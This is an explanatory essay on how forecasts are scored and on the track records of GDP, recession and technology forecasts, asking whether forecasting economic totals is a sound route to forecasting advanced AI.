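# Are economic totals easier to forecast than technologies, and what does that mean for AI?

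## How forecasts are scored, and the argument to be tested

Governments, central banks and international bodies regularly publish forecasts of national totals, especially gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services that a country produces in a year. Engineers, investors and expert panels more often try to predict particular technologies, for example when a vaccine will arrive or what a unit of computing will cost. Many people believe that forecasters do better with totals than with technologies. Some conclude from this that the best way to forecast advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is to forecast its effects on the economy.

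The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil stated the belief in a general form. Kurzweil (2006) granted that nobody can tell how a particular project will turn out, but offered to give a figure "likely to be correct" for the cost of a unit of computing in 2010, or of sequencing one base pair of DNA in 2012. He compared this to a gas, in which no one can predict the path of a single molecule but physicists can predict the behavior of trillions of them together very precisely. However, the quantities he called predictable were the costs of whole technologies, not GDP, so the division between predictable and unpredictable may not exactly match the division between the economy and its inventions.

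### What a forecast can be about

A forecast's target is the quantity, event or date it predicts. Some targets are levels, meaning the size of something at a given time. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a review for a grantmaking foundation, quotes a 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. Other targets are growth rates. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises the US Congress, gives roughly a two-thirds chance in its *Economic Outlook Slides* (2026) that real GDP (GDP adjusted for inflation) will grow by between 0.5% and 3.9% in 2026. A target can also be an event that either happens or does not, such as a new Moon landing before 2030.

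Dates are the fourth kind, and the most common in talk about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labor, which sounds like a similar milestone, was 2116, 69 years later. The same kind of survey one year earlier had given medians of 2060 and 2164, which are 13 and 48 years later than the newer ones.

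Forecasts on any subject can use any kind of target. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts a multiple-choice question about an economic total: whether a country's GDP growth would accelerate, decelerate or stay about the same over five years. Kurzweil's DNA figure expresses a technology as a level. Comparing economists' growth forecasts with engineers' predicted dates of invention therefore mixes a difference in subject with a difference in the kind of target.

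Grading also needs resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding how a question came out. Muehlhauser contrasts a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check, with a 1964 forecast of a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Wide access could mean thousands of people or billions. Of the six precise forecasts in Muehlhauser's list, five concern a statistic for a whole country, region or planet, while four of the five vague ones concern technologies. Muehlhauser picked them as illustrations, so the count proves little, but it raises the possibility that totals are thought easier to forecast partly because agencies publish official figures for them. Even official figures don't always settle a question. The researchers who checked a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000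 found two sources that disagreed substantially.

The forecast horizon, the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome, matters as much as the wording. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026), which proposes standards for forecasts that serve small farmers, gives the example of predicting when the monsoon will start. A forecast issued a few days before the rains may have a lower error than one issued on a fixed calendar date. An evaluator who mixes the two, or does not say which one the score describes, can make a forecasting method look far better than it is.

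### Error, and the unit that measures it

The simplest score for a numerical forecast is the average absolute error. One takes the gap between each forecast *f* and its outcome *Y*, ignores the sign, and averages over all *N* forecasts:

average absolute error = (1/*N*) × Σ |*f* − *Y*|

CBO's *Economic Forecasting Record* (2023), a review of the office's own forecasts, uses this measure and three others. The average error keeps the signs, so it shows whether a forecaster leans high or low, but misses of +1 and −1 cancel to zero. The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared error, which gives a single large miss more weight than several small ones. The two-thirds spread is the width of the range that contains the middle two-thirds of the errors.

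All of these measures depend on the unit. Suppose GDP stands at 100 and a forecaster expects it to grow by 2%, but it grows by 1%. The forecast level is 102 and the true level is 101, so the error in the level is about 1%, yet forecast growth was twice the true figure. Both descriptions are correct, and a writer can make macroeconomic forecasters look good or bad by choosing between them. Economists usually report the gap in percentage points, here 1.0. If the same mistake recurs every year for ten years, the error in the level grows to about 10%, with a forecast of 121.9 against a true level of 110.5.

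A recent case has the same shape. In 2025 the White House Council of Economic Advisers projected real growth of about 4% a year through 2028. According to CRFB's *Trump CEA Projections Tracker*, kept by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, growth came to around 2.5% in fiscal year 2025 and 2.2% in fiscal year 2026. The projected rate was thus about 60% too high in one year and 80% too high in the next, while GDP itself ended somewhat more than 2% below the projected level. (CRFB had to reconstruct the council's growth rates from published charts, so the yearly figures are approximate.)

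The unit can even change which forecasting method scores best. Clements and Hendry (1993), in *On the limitations of comparing mean squared forecast errors*, showed that a method may beat its rivals when forecasts are compared in levels but lose to one of them when they are compared in changes, although levels and changes are two ways of writing the same process.

Another problem with percentage errors is that they shrink as quantities grow. If customers buy bread independently of one another, a shop that sells 100 loaves on an average day will see random swings of about 10 loaves, or 10%. A chain that sells 10,000 will see swings of about 100, or 1%. The chain's forecaster will look ten times more accurate than the shop's without knowing anything more. *Scaling-aware rating of Poisson-limited demand forecasts* (2022) calls this the "naïve scaling trap". GDP covers far more purchases than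 any bakery chain handles, so some of its advantage in percentage error may come from size alone.

The choice of years matters too. Take a forecaster who says 2.0% every year:

| Year | Forecast growth (%) | Actual growth (%) | Absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 4.0 |

The average absolute error is 0.43 points over the first three years and 1.33 over all four, with year 4 accounting for three-quarters of the total absolute error. The root mean square error rises more, from 0.44 to 2.04. Since forecasters tend to miss recessions, they will look much more accurate over a calm stretch of years than over one that includes a crash.

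### Scoring probabilities

Careful forecasters state a probability for events that either happen or do not. The Brier score takes the gap between that probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares it, and averages over many questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event 80% scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

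Squaring the errors rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a website where members of the public enter forecasts, gives the example of a simpler rule under which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, and higher scores are better. Under that rule, someone who knows that a fair die shows a six one time in six would do better on average by saying 5%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the true probability earns about 0.14 on average, against 0.15 for an answer of 5% and 0.16 for an answer of 30%. Statisticians call a rule proper if the true probability earns the best average score. Metaculus uses another proper rule, based on logarithms, that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

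A good Brier score may only reflect easy questions. If one event in ten on a list comes true, a person who answers 10% to every question scores 0.09 without knowing anything about any particular event. Muehlhauser warns against ranking forecasters who work on different phenomena for the same reason. Sports or weather forecasters may score better than people who forecast rare disasters without being more skilled.

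### Baselines and skill

An error of one percentage point on growth, a Brier score of 0.2 and a ten-year miss on a date have no common unit. Skill supplies one by asking how much a forecast improves on a simple baseline:

skill = 1 − (the forecast's error ÷ the baseline's error)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a forecast that only matches the baseline has a skill of 0. Skill has no lower limit, and a negative skill means the baseline was more accurate than the forecast. In an exercise from EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for weather forecasters, the baseline misses the temperature by 2 degrees on average and the forecaster has a skill of 0.25, so the forecaster's average miss is 1.5 degrees.

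The no-change forecast predicts that the latest value will persist. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) explains why it often does well. When a quantity moves by random steps that average zero, as stock prices roughly do, the latest value is the best possible forecast, and any method that seems to beat it does so by luck. For quantities that keep growing or shrinking, trend extrapolation is harder to beat. One version, called the drift method in the textbook *Introduction to Forecasting*, extends a straight line from the first observation through the last. If GDP rose from 100 to 110 over five years, the forecast for the sixth is 112. The same prediction can be both kinds of forecast, since predicting that growth will stay at 2% is a no-change forecast of the growth rate and a trend forecast of GDP.

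In both examples, the forecaster's skill depends on the baseline. The forecaster who expected GDP of 102 missed the true level by 1, but so did anyone who expected it to stay at 100, so the forecast had no skill in levels against a no-change baseline. The forecaster who always predicts 2.0% growth does better than a no-change forecast of growth, with a skill of 0.56 over years 2 and 3 and 0.21 over years 2 to 4. Against a baseline of 2.0% every year, the same forecasts have zero skill.

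Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects that skill measures progress toward a perfect forecast, which no forecaster can make when the starting conditions are uncertain. Skill also misleads when the record is short, as it often is for long-range forecasts. Wheatcroft shows that if two equally good forecasting systems are scored by squared error, the expected skill of one against the other is 1 − *N*/(*N* − 2), where *N* is the number of forecasts. That is −0.11 with 20 forecasts and −1 with four, even though the systems are equally good.

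For many predictions about technology, nobody can compute skill. A one-off invention, for example, has no previous value to hold constant as a baseline. Metaculus scores yes-or-no questions against a flat 50%. Muehlhauser suggests polling educated people at the time, or continuing a past trend where data exist, but found that most long-range forecasting exercises allow no such comparison.

### The argument in four premises

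The case for forecasting AI through totals needs all of the following:

1. Forecasters make smaller errors about totals than about technologies.
2. The cause lies in identifiable features of totals.
3. Some AI targets share those features.
4. The features will persist as AI advances.

Track records can settle whether premise 1 is true. If premise 2 is false, the good record of forecasts of economic totals might be due to accidents such as short horizons or clear official statistics, and that record would give no reason to expect the same accuracy about AI.

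Premise 3 has some support outside economics. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power and capital investment have real predictive value, even though the field has no resolved forecasts of advanced AI to check itself against. Many people forecast AI in terms of GDP. The essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* collects examples, including the researcher Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of economic impact, which it prefers to "more leading, speculative indicators" of what AI may do. *Economists should track the speed and magnitude of AI* observes that a new model or test result appears practically every day, while much of the key economic data comes out once a year for whole industries.

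The essay against GDP raises an objection that holds even if all four premises are true. Growth is a delayed effect of AI capabilities, so extrapolating GDP to predict AI is like extrapolating global temperatures to predict fossil fuel use. The essay focuses on the moment when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, which may come years before growth picks up. An accurate GDP forecast could therefore fail to predict the moment its user cares about.

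Premise 4 rules out a structural break, a lasting change in how a quantity behaves that makes its past a poor guide to its future. Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang, in a post shared under the title *Interesting shallow round up of reasons*, point out that trend growth in GDP per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, even with the arrival of steam engines, electricity and the internet. They count this as a reason to doubt that AI will soon bring explosive growth. But David Roodman's model, which the essay against GDP also discusses, starts from thousands of years of world output and projects that output will grow without limit, with a median date of 2047. Both extrapolate a total, but from different stretches of the past.

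Premise 1 can hold when forecasts are scored by error but fail when they are scored by skill. GDP usually changes by a few percent a year, so a forecast of no change is usually close to its level, as is an expert's forecast. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026), a paper on weather and climate models, states the general rule that the more predictable a quantity is, the better the naive forecast does and the harder it is to beat. Suppose the price of a component falls from 100 to 50 in five years, and an engineer had predicted 60. The engineer missed by 20% of the true price and a no-change forecast missed by 100%, so the engineer's skill is 0.8. An economist who misses the level of GDP by 1%, when a no-change forecast also misses by 1%, has a twentieth of the engineer's error but no skill.

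A finance ministry planning next year's budget needs only a forecast with small errors, whatever keeps them small. Someone who wants to learn about AI from a GDP forecast also needs the forecast to have skill, because one that repeats last year's growth rate contains no information about AI. Such a forecast has small errors only while the economy resembles its recent past. So if premise 1 is a claim about error, it already depends partly on the stability that premise 4 assumes. If advanced AI ended that stability, the forecaster who says 2.0% every year would make more errors like the one in year 4, in either direction.

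## How accurate forecasts of GDP and other national totals have been

Forecasts of US growth have had fairly small errors. Government and private forecasters looking two to five years ahead miss the average annual growth rate by about one percentage point. But beyond a horizon of somewhere between six and eighteen months, they do no better than someone who predicts average growth every time, and their errors are by far the largest when growth departs from its average.

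### The next four quarters

In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks a few dozen economists each quarter for their forecasts. Stark (2010), in *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, scored the survey's forecasts of real GDP growth in a single quarter from 1985 to 2007. Growth was measured at an annual rate, meaning how much the economy would grow if it kept up that quarter's pace for a year.

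Stark compared the economists with a no-change forecast of growth and with an autoregressive forecast, which uses the past relationship between growth in one quarter and growth in the quarters before it. In the simplest version:

next quarter's growth = *a* + *b* × latest quarter's growth

Suppose past data give *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.4. After a quarter of 5% growth, the method predicts 3.5% for the next quarter, then 2.9%, then 2.7%, gradually approaching the long-run average of 2.5% implied by *a* and *b*. Stark re-estimated the relationship every quarter from the previous 60 quarters, using only figures that were public at the time.

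| Forecast for | Root mean square error (points) | Skill against no change | Skill against autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 1.40 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 1 quarter ahead | 1.65 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 2 quarters ahead | 1.76 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 3 quarters ahead | 1.81 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 4 quarters ahead | 1.78 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

(Skill here is based on root mean square errors.)

The economists beat the no-change forecast at every horizon, but that forecast is easy to beat because quarterly growth varies so much that the latest figure is a poor guide to the next. They were clearly more accurate than the autoregression only for the current quarter, for which they already had some monthly figures. Stark found no reliable difference between the two from the next quarter on. The period also favored forecasters, because quarterly US growth varied much less between the mid-1980s and the recession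 of 2007 to 2009 than in earlier decades. CBO counts that calm as another change that most forecasters failed to foresee.

Forecasters do better with some other national figures. Their forecasts of the unemployment rate a year ahead had a skill of 0.29 against an autoregression, and 0.21 against one that used the latest monthly data. But their forecasts of the interest rate on ten-year government bonds three or four quarters ahead had no skill against a no-change forecast.

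Statisticians also keep revising GDP after they first publish it. The survey's error for the current quarter is 1.40 points when scored against the first release and 1.92 when scored against the figures available in 2010. Its skill changes less, because revisions also raise the baselines' errors. Measures of the outcome itself can disagree too. The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) reports that US GDP fell at an annual rate of 0.6% in the first quarter of 2025, while gross domestic income, which adds up everyone's income and should equal GDP, rose at a rate of 1.0%. That 1.6-point gap is larger than the survey's typical error for the current quarter when scored against the first release.

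Federal Reserve economists write internal forecasts, known as the Greenbook and later the Tealbook. Stark cites a 2007 study by Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright that reached similar results on the relative accuracy of the Greenbook's output forecasts. Chudik and Martínez García, writing for the Dallas Fed, compared the staff's inflation forecasts for the next four quarters with private ones from before the pandemic and found the two about equally accurate on average.

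### Where the skill runs out

Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, set out to find the last horizon at which a forecast still contains information. They took the average forecasts that the firm Consensus Economics collects for the G7 countries and the euro area, up to six quarters ahead, from the mid-1990s to 2016. Their baseline predicts the quantity's average every time. A forecast is informative, by their definition, if

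average of (outcome − forecast)² < average of (outcome − average outcome)²

The right-hand side is the variance of the outcomes. Breitung and Knüppel began with forecasts for the current quarter and moved one quarter further ahead at a time until the forecasts failed a statistical test. They did this with two tests, one that compares the two sides of the inequality directly and one that checks whether growth tended to be higher when the forecast was higher.

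For quarterly GDP growth, the median limit across the eight economies was 1.5 quarters on the direct comparison and 2 on the correlation test. The limit was 2 quarters for the US on both, 1 for Japan and Canada, and 3 for the UK. Only Italy and France had longer limits, of 5 and 4 quarters, and only on the correlation test. For consumer price inflation over the previous year, the limit was 3 quarters. At longer horizons, forecasters predict values close to the average. In 2016 their longer-range forecasts of US inflation settled near 2.3%, compared with an average of 2.27% over the whole period.

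Other studies found that forecasts stay informative further ahead, largely because they defined growth differently. Breitung and Knüppel cite Isiklar and Lahiri, who found that forecasts of growth over a whole year are informative up to six quarters ahead. The Bundesbank's *The trouble with predictions* (2018) explains why the definition matters. Growth over the past year is roughly the sum of the last four quarterly rates. Suppose an economy normally grows by 0.5% a quarter, or 2% a year, but has just grown by 1% in each of three quarters. A forecaster who knows nothing about the coming quarter can assume the usual 0.5% and predict 3.5% for the year. That will usually beat a baseline of 2%, although all of the advantage comes from quarters that have already happened.

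The Bundesbank researchers concluded that even with this help, forecasts of growth three calendar years ahead are not informative. Central banks in the euro area publish projections that far ahead, and the researchers suggest reading them as scenarios.

These limits may be somewhat too short. Breitung and Knüppel warn that their tests can miss weak predictive power, especially in a small sample, and that a better method might predict further ahead than the forecasters they studied. So far there is little sign of such a method. Croushore (2025) quotes Clark and Mertens, who rate professional surveys as "competitive (albeit not fully optimal)" predictors in a recent summary of the research.

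### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, professional forecasters expected the US economy to grow by 2.1% in 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Professional Forecasters' Past Performance and the 2025 Economic Outlook* (2024). In January, CBO forecast 1.9%, measured from the last quarter of one year to the last quarter of the next. After tariffs rose and immigration fell, CBO had cut its forecast to 1.4% by September. The Federal Reserve's forecast was 1.6% and the White House budget office's was 1.8%, according to the American Action Forum's *How CBO's Latest Economic Projections Compare to Other Forecasts*. The following January, CBO (2026) estimated that growth in 2025 had been 1.9%, which made its original forecast more accurate than its revised one.

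After falling in the first quarter of 2025, GDP grew at annual rates of 3.8% and 4.4% in the next two. These swings largely cancelled out, and with most of the data in, the St. Louis Fed's *Revisiting Professional Forecasters' Past Performance and the Outlook for 2026* (2025) called the forecasts for 2025 "rather accurate". The forecasts also showed some skill. Growth averaged 2.4% over the four quarters of 2024, so a no-change forecast would have been too high if the final figure for 2025 stays near 2%. However, a habitual forecast of 2% would have been as accurate as the professionals' forecasts.

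*How Good Were 2025 Forecasts?*, a blog post on Economist Writing Every Day, also gives forecasters good marks for inflation, which they predicted exactly, at 2.7%. It adds that a forecast of a 22% chance of recession "look[s] fine" because no recession occurred. But a year without a recession was the more likely outcome whether the true chance was 5% or 40%, so it is almost no evidence that 22% was accurate.

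Forecasts for 2026 changed more. In November 2025 the survey's economists expected growth of 1.8%, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters Predict Slightly Higher Growth in 2025 and 2026*. They expected 2.5% three months later (*First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters*) and 2.2% in the next survey (*Second Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters*). All three figures are well inside CBO's two-thirds range for the year, 0.5% to 3.9%.

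### Recessions

The US had no recession in 2025, and forecasts are worst for years that do have one. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) measured how bad those forecasts are. They collected forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014, using the monthly averages from Consensus Economics and the forecasts that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes every April and October. They counted a recession whenever a country's GDP fell over a calendar year, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases, or about 12%. They counted a recession as predicted if the forecast was for negative growth.

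| Forecast made in | Recessions foreseen by the consensus (of 153) | Recessions foreseen by the IMF (of 153) | False alarms by the consensus | Average overestimate of growth in recession years, consensus (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5.9 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 17 | 18 | 4.8 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 81 | 27 | 2.0 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 113 | 33 | 0.4 |

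Consensus forecasts made in April of the year before predicted 5 of the 153 recessions, all 5 in 2008 or later. Those made in October of the recession year still showed growth in 35 of the countries whose output was falling. As yes-or-no predictions of recession, the April forecasts were right in 1,150 of the 1,306 cases. Never predicting a recession would have been right in 1,153.

This count is a little unfair to the forecasters. An economist who sees an 80% chance of 3% growth and a 20% chance of a 3% fall would be right to publish the average, 1.8% growth, even though a recession is quite possible. Forecasters who saw such a risk would therefore publish forecasts that were low but still positive. In April of the year before, though, the forecasts for recession years averaged about 3%, close to the forecasts for ordinary years. The two began to diverge only around the middle of that year.

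These 153 recessions are not independent cases of forecasting failure. Forty of them happened in 2009, and Greece accounts for six, one for each year from 2008 to 2013. The evidence comes from a handful of international slumps and a larger number of national ones. Even so, the pattern was much the same in rich and poorer countries, and when An and colleagues left out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis.

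Forecasters were also slow to absorb news. If a forecast already reflects everything known, the next revision should be as likely to go up as down, whatever the last one was. An and colleagues compared the revisions forecasters made between October and April with those they made over the next six months. When the consensus forecast fell by one point in the first period, it tended to fall by another 0.35 points in the second. The IMF's forecast tended to fall by another 0.21 points. In recession years, forecasters made revisions faster and the tests no longer showed this pattern, but the forecasts still did not catch up with events until late in the year.

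An and colleagues offer three explanations for why forecasters miss recessions, without settling on one. Forecasters may lack the information, because some recessions start with shocks that no one can foresee. They may lack the incentive, since an economist can lose more reputation by wrongly predicting a recession than by missing one along with everybody else. Or they may be reluctant to give up what they already believe. The researchers lean somewhat toward a lack of information because forecasters also underestimate booms, which fear of looking alarmist can't explain. They defined a boom as a year of growth more than one standard deviation above the country's average, and even in December of such a year the forecasts were still about 1.5 percentage points too low.

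The IMF's record is similar to that of private forecasters. Their errors had a correlation above 0.9 across all years. For forecasts made in October for the following year, the private consensus was more accurate than the IMF in 47 of the 63 countries, though the difference was statistically significant in only 14. An and colleagues did not compare the IMF with a simple baseline, but because its errors are so close to those of the consensus, it probably stops beating one at a similar horizon.

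### Five years, ten years and the long-run average

Defenders of macroeconomic forecasting can reply that economies recover from recessions, so the average growth rate is what matters over ten or twenty years. Someone who wants to know how rich the world will be in 2040 doesn't need to know which year the next recession will start.

CBO's record gives the reply some support. Its 2023 review covers forecasts of average growth over two years and over five, going back to about 1980. The average absolute error was 1.0 points for the two-year forecasts and only 0.8 for the five-year ones, because ups and downs partly cancel over a longer span. The White House did slightly worse, with errors of 1.1 and 1.0, and a consensus of about 50 private forecasters did exactly as well as CBO. (CBO compares itself with these rivals and not with a simple baseline, so its review measures error but not skill.)

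But yearly growth errors accumulate in the level of GDP, so the five-year forecasts miss the level by about 4% and the two-year forecasts by about 2%. Some other national totals are even harder to forecast. CBO (2026) found that its June 2024 projections missed federal revenue in fiscal year 2025 by 6% and federal spending by 2%. The 6% miss equals CBO's average revenue miss at that horizon in the past.

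How much a missed recession matters over a decade depends on the recovery. Suppose an economist forecasts growth of 2.5% a year for ten years, but GDP falls 2% in one of them. If the economy never makes up the loss, GDP ends the decade about 4% lower than forecast and average growth is about 2.05%. If fast growth afterward makes up the loss, the ten-year forecast is still right. Until the early 1990s, the US economy usually grew rapidly for several quarters after a recession. Recoveries have been much slower since then, and forecasters who expected the old pattern overestimated growth in the years after a downturn.

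The reply also assumes that the long-run average holds still, and it has not. Output per hour worked is one of the main inputs to CBO's growth forecasts, and CBO finds three shifts in its trend since the Second World War:

| Period | Growth in US output per hour worked (% a year) | What forecasters expected |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly 25 years to 1973 | 2.8 | |
| 1974 to the mid-1990s | about 1.5 | the old trend, so their growth forecasts for the late 1970s were too high |
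| 1997 to about 2005 | more than 3 | too little growth, for the first several years |
| 2006 to 2022 | 1.4 | too much growth, especially after the recession of 2007 to 2009 |

An economist in 1973 who extended the old trend would have overestimated output per hour by about 14% in 1983 and almost 30% in 1993. No single US recession since the Second World War has caused as large an error in a long-range forecast. CBO says such shifts in productivity growth are hard to foresee and easy to identify only several years later.

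Forecasters who miss a recession can also miss part of a change in the long-run trend. According to CBO, the slowdown after 1973 was partly due to that year's recession, and the slowdown after 2006 was partly due to the severe recession that began in 2007 and the weak recovery from it.

Errors in long-range forecasts tend to run in the same direction for years rather than vary randomly. Both CBO and the Federal Reserve tended to predict too little growth through the 1980s and 1990s and have tended to predict too much since 2000. CBO's average error on two-year growth forecasts is close to zero because the earlier underestimates offset the later overestimates. Errors in interest rate forecasts did not cancel in this way. Forecasters kept expecting rates to return to their old level, and CBO's five-year forecasts of short-term rates were too high by an average of 1.2 percentage points.

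Few forecasts for more than five years ahead are old enough to score. CBO has published eleven-year forecasts only since 1992, but it does give ranges for its forecasts. In February 2026 it gave a two-thirds chance that nominal GDP, which includes price rises, would grow by an average of between 3.7% and 6.0% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2026, and by between 2.7% and 5.1% a year to the end of 2036. The two ranges are almost equally wide, but the top of the range implies a GDP about 4% larger than the bottom does after two years and about 32% larger after twelve. Another change in productivity growth as large as those in 1974, 1997 or 2006 could move the economy most of the way from the middle of the range to its edge.

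The 1997 shift is the most relevant of the three to AI. CBO traces it to faster technological progress, especially in information technology, and to firms' heavy investment in the new equipment. Forecasters underestimated the extra growth for several years, even though computers were already familiar and the growth had already begun.

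## How accurate expert predictions of particular inventions have been

Some people foresaw the spread of computers decades before it raised growth in the late 1990s. In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century, including "pervasive business use of computers". The list also included human hibernation for months or years, which is still not possible.

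Several researchers have checked lists of predictions like this one, and the share that came true ranged from 14% to 76% across their studies. Much of that range comes from how they chose and graded the predictions, so the studies give only a rough idea of how well experts foresee inventions, and an even rougher idea of whether economists do better at forecasting GDP.

### Hits and misses

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made over those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise improved accuracy little, if at all, and expertise in the particular field made no difference.

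Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight technical experts independently grade each item on Kahn and Wiener's list. The grades were 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true), 2 (a good one that came true), 3 (not yet), 4 (wrong) and 5 (what were they thinking?). About 45% of the items had an average grade of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, the four best-rated items included business computers and "direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers". The four worst-rated included two kinds of hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

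Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, graded 300 forecasts in work for the US Defense Department. A forecast passed if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon before or after the predicted year, so one made in 1990 for 2000 passed if the event came between 1997 and 2003. The pass rate was 38% to 39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones.

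*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000. The analysts could establish what had happened for 435 of 761 forecasts, including 128 about technology, of which 37% passed. Pass rates varied widely between reports. In a 1972 NASA study that extended numerical trends, 19 of 28 forecasts passed, compared with about one in six in a 1964 study by the research organization RAND that relied on expert opinion. RAND's experts predicted, for example, that soldiers would have a lightweight personal rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942.

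The highest accuracy figure comes from Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 predictions for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade those in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as achieved if a tested system existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even if no army had adopted it. The average grade was 0.76. For the prediction that a tank or gun would operate unmanned, six graders gave 1, one gave 0.7 and one gave 0. For a combat aircraft with tilting rotors, six gave 0.5 and one gave 0.

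Japan has the longest continuous record of expert predictions about technology. About every five years since 1971, its government has surveyed one or two thousand experts on when each of several hundred developments will happen. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which respondents answer once, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. Twelve expert panels graded the first five surveys, which covered about 4,300 topics, and found that around 70% of the topics had come true at least partly (Yokoo, 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*).

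Most of those were only partial successes. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the position roughly 20 years after each survey:

| Survey | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The falling share of full successes could reflect changes in the survey topics rather than worse forecasting by Japan's experts. Later surveys had more topics about how technologies spread through society, which panels found hard to judge and often marked as partly realized. They also had fewer easy topics. Experts expected 24% of the topics in the first survey to be realized fairly soon, compared with 2% in the fifth.

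*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, by Karnofsky, covers predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The firm Arb Research searched their nonfiction for him and had contractors help grade hundreds of predictions. Among predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead and had a clear outcome, Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road.

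### What a hit rate leaves out

The rule for counting can move a hit rate a long way without any dispute about the facts:

| Predictions | Stricter count | Looser count |
|---|---|---|
| 81 military predictions (Kott and Perconti) | 73% (more than half true) | 89% (a field that still looks promising) |
| 1,149 topics in Japan's 1992 survey (*Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*) | 10% (fully realized) | 68% (fully or partly realized) |
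| 66 predictions by Asimov (Karnofsky) | 35% (ambiguous cases count as misses) | 44% (ambiguous cases left out) |
| 325 predictions by Clarke (Karnofsky) | 40% (ambiguous cases count as misses) | 47% (ambiguous cases left out) |

Graders often dispute the facts, though. Muehlhauser notes that Albright's eight panelists differed greatly in how many of the 100 innovations they thought had happened. They mostly agreed about satellite broadcasts but disagreed about vague items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Averaging their grades can also give odd results. If seven panelists say that an item came true and give it a 2, and the eighth gives it a 3 because it hasn't happened yet, the average is 2.125 and the item fails. If four give it a 1 and four give it a 3, the average is 2 and it passes.

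Mullins also graded forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's book and passed 12 of 32, or 37.5%. That is fairly close to the panel's 45%, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because Mullins drew on the whole book and graded by date, while the panel graded a single list by impression.

The vaguest predictions can't be graded as simply right or wrong. Muehlhauser's 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, the foundation that commissioned Mullins's study, quotes a 1964 forecast of "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" by 2000. This could mean a universal vaccine, one vaccine against several diseases, or the wide use of ordinary vaccines, which doctors had already been giving for decades. Another 1964 forecast was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a computer that could beat people at chess but do nothing else would count. Mullins rated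 41% of the checked forecasts as needing at least moderate interpretation.

Measured accuracy also depends on which predictions researchers include and how they reword them. Kott and Perconti dropped predictions that were too vague, and they turned statements such as "it is possible, if research succeeds" into flat predictions. Some of the remaining predictions contradicted each other. For example, one was that an electromagnetic gun would operate from an aircraft, and another was that such guns would not be available on ground or air platforms. Nobody counted the technologies that arrived without anyone on the list having predicted them, which Kott and Perconti consider a more serious omission. An expert could therefore score perfectly and still miss the most important invention of the period.

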